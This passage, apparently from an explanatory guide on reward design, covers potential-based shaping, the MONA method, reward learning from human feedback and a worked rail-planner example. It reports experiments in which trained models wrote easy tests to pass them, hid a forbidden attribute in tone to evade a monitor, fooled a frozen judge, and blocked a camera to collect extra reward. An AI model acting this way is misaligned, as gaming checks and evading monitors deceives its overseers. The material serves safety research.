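With rewards of +2 and 0, the system can gain reward by going back and forth, as in the dog-training example. With +2 and −2, the two successful routes earn the same total reward, so even a tiny penalty per move makes the direct route best.

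Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the general rule in 1999. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is a number for each situation, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards, and γ = 1 means that they count in full. In the corridor, γ is 1 and Φ is −2 times the distance to the goal. Moving from distance 3 to distance 2 therefore adds −4 − (−6) = 2, and moving back adds −2.

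Over T moves, the discounted additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the robot starts and not on what it does. Every plan gains the same amount, 6 points in the corridor, so the plan that was best before is still best.

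The argument depends on three conditions. The potential must depend only on the situation and stay fixed during training. The γ in the formula must equal the discount factor that the system applies to its rewards. The potential must be zero at the end of every attempt, including attempts that fail or run out of time.

The requirement that the potential be zero at every ending is easy to overlook. Suppose one plan always leaves the robot a step short of the goal. Another reaches the goal 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot six steps away. Without shaping, the plans earn 0 and 3 on average. If the designer adds +2 for each step toward the goal and −2 for each step away, but makes no adjustment when an attempt fails, the safe plan earns 4 and the risky one earns 0.3 × 16 − 0.7 × 6 = 0.6, so shaping reverses their order. Setting the potential to zero at every ending adds 2 points for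 each step still remaining, which changes the totals to 6 and 9. The larger addition for finishing farther away only offsets the deductions for getting there.

This proof doesn't show that shaping speeds up learning. With ordinary GRPO and γ = 1, correct shaping has no effect if the trainer adds up the rewards for each attempt, because every attempt at a problem gains the same constant and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping can help only if the training method credits each step separately.

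The basic credits in TRACE cancel in much the same way, but the final value isn't zero, so an agent that gathers the right evidence and then gives the wrong answer keeps its credit for the evidence. This is useful early in training, when correct answers are rare, but it also means the guarantee doesn't apply. Tao and colleagues suspect that too much turn credit can make gathering evidence outweigh answering correctly, which would fit the lower scores.

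### Training one step at a time

Shaping that meets all the conditions leaves the best plan unchanged, even if that plan cheats. If a robot earns the most reward by covering a camera, covering it will still earn the most after the designer adds a potential. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) therefore changed which plans training encourages.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow. In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), each action gets credit only for

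its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer approves an action based on how useful they expect it to be later, without seeing what it leads to. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight rather than from the results.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program. It received one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the program passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by making them easier.

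The model trained the ordinary way wrote simple tests and scored high on them, but it did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had prompted the model to program badly at first so that training could improve it.

In another experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, such as by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the nationality on the application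 greatly reduced this model's score but didn't affect the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The last experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect another reward. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed to look more steps ahead to perform well. Some intermediate settings still gave good performance without cheating.

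MONA loses its protection if the approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a frozen model made from each summary. The model being trained learned to slant its summaries so that nationality would influence the decision without the frozen model detecting it. Step scores based on how often continuations succeed have the same weakness, although they can work well when the final check is sound.

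The method also misses any good plan whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. They think such a move would be hard, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. MONA also can't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

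In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because those systems could do only limited harm. That reason looks weaker now that agents have attacked Hugging Face during a test, though the attack doesn't show that MONA would have prevented it. What developers would lose by using MONA in a realistic task is still unknown, so they can't yet compare that loss with the reduction in risk.

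### Learning the reward from people

People can't judge every step of millions of attempts, so a reward model usually has to learn to predict their judgements. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback for training such models: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons of two attempts, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between such groups. They trained reward models on each kind, then used those models to train simulated robots and cars in ten environments.

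Scores and comparisons for groups of situations generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. The group scores were also less affected when the researchers added errors. But a program generated all the feedback from the true reward, and its group scores were averages of the true step rewards. Most people couldn't give feedback that detailed, so the ranking may be different with human teachers.

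Combining all six kinds wasn't reliably better than using one. Averaging the reward models matched the best single kind for a running robot, but did no better than the average single kind for a walking robot. Agreement with the true reward was also a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in training. In one environment, the learned rewards agreed closely with the true ones but produced mediocre agents, while in another, agents came close to expert performance despite weak agreement. A developer therefore has to test a learned reward by training an agent on it.

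People may also leave out something important. Suppose someone repeatedly shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The path passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person wasn't paying attention to it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this variation to decide what the robot should ask about. When people control a feature carefully, it varies little between demonstrations. If a relevant feature varies a lot, the robot names it, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It then learns how to handle the laptop from the new demonstrations and everything else from the old ones.

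In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and letting people watch the robot's attempt first lowered it by 0.016. When the method gave explanations but weighted old and new demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017, perhaps because people had relaxed their control of the other features. Explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 preferred them. The gain is small, but the study suggests that recording what each demonstration was meant to show helps.

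### Designing the reward for a rail planner

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to plan train journeys from written requests. The agent can search timetables and prices, and a program checks that the trains exist, that the route visits the right cities, and that the traveller arrives on time and within budget. A reasonable procedure has seven steps, illustrated here with invented figures.

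1. Measure the success rate (evidence). The agent tries 200 requests eight times each. It always succeeds on 30, sometimes on 50 and never on 120. GRPO can learn only from the 50 with mixed results. The developer should try some of the 120 more often, because an agent with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about 66% of the time, but 64 times in a row only about 4% of the time.

2. Check the verifier (evidence, though the sample size is a judgement). The developer reads some of the plans that passed and finds one that allows four minutes to change between stations on opposite sides of a city. The best remedy is to correct the program and keep the request, then measure the success rate again.

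3. Train on verdicts where results are mixed (evidence, mostly from mathematics and programming). A well-tuned run with verdicts alone also gives the developer something to compare more complicated methods with.

4. Find help for the requests that the agent never solves (evidence for each option, judgement for the order). If accurate plans are cheap to produce, demonstrations are a good place to start. Otherwise, the developer can add easier requests, with three cities instead of six. They should still require a search, since the small model in the maze learned useless shortcuts from puzzles that were too easy. Explanations such as "the last train leaves at 21:40" are worth training on if the agent plans better with them in its prompt.

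5. Add step scores if progress is still slow (limited evidence). An exact check can penalize a train that doesn't exist. To reward progress, the developer can use a potential of −1 for each requested city not yet on the route, and zero at every ending. Scores from a learned judge should have a small weight beside the verdict, and only experiments can show how small.

6. Choose which actions need approval one at a time (judgement). Buying a ticket or writing to a hotel has consequences outside the timetable, so a person could judge these actions before seeing their results. The evidence for MONA comes from three small, artificial tasks, and feedback on people's planning operations also worked best in a game where the right operation was known.

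7. Test on new requests with a different check (evidence for the need, judgement for the design). The test should include unfamiliar cities, longer journeys and cancelled trains, which will show whether the agent has kept more than one route. Experienced travel agents can rate the plans without seeing the program's verdicts. If the program's scores rise and the travel agents' ratings don't, the agent is probably exploiting the program. The developer can use the ratings to find the fault, but after training on them will need another independent check.
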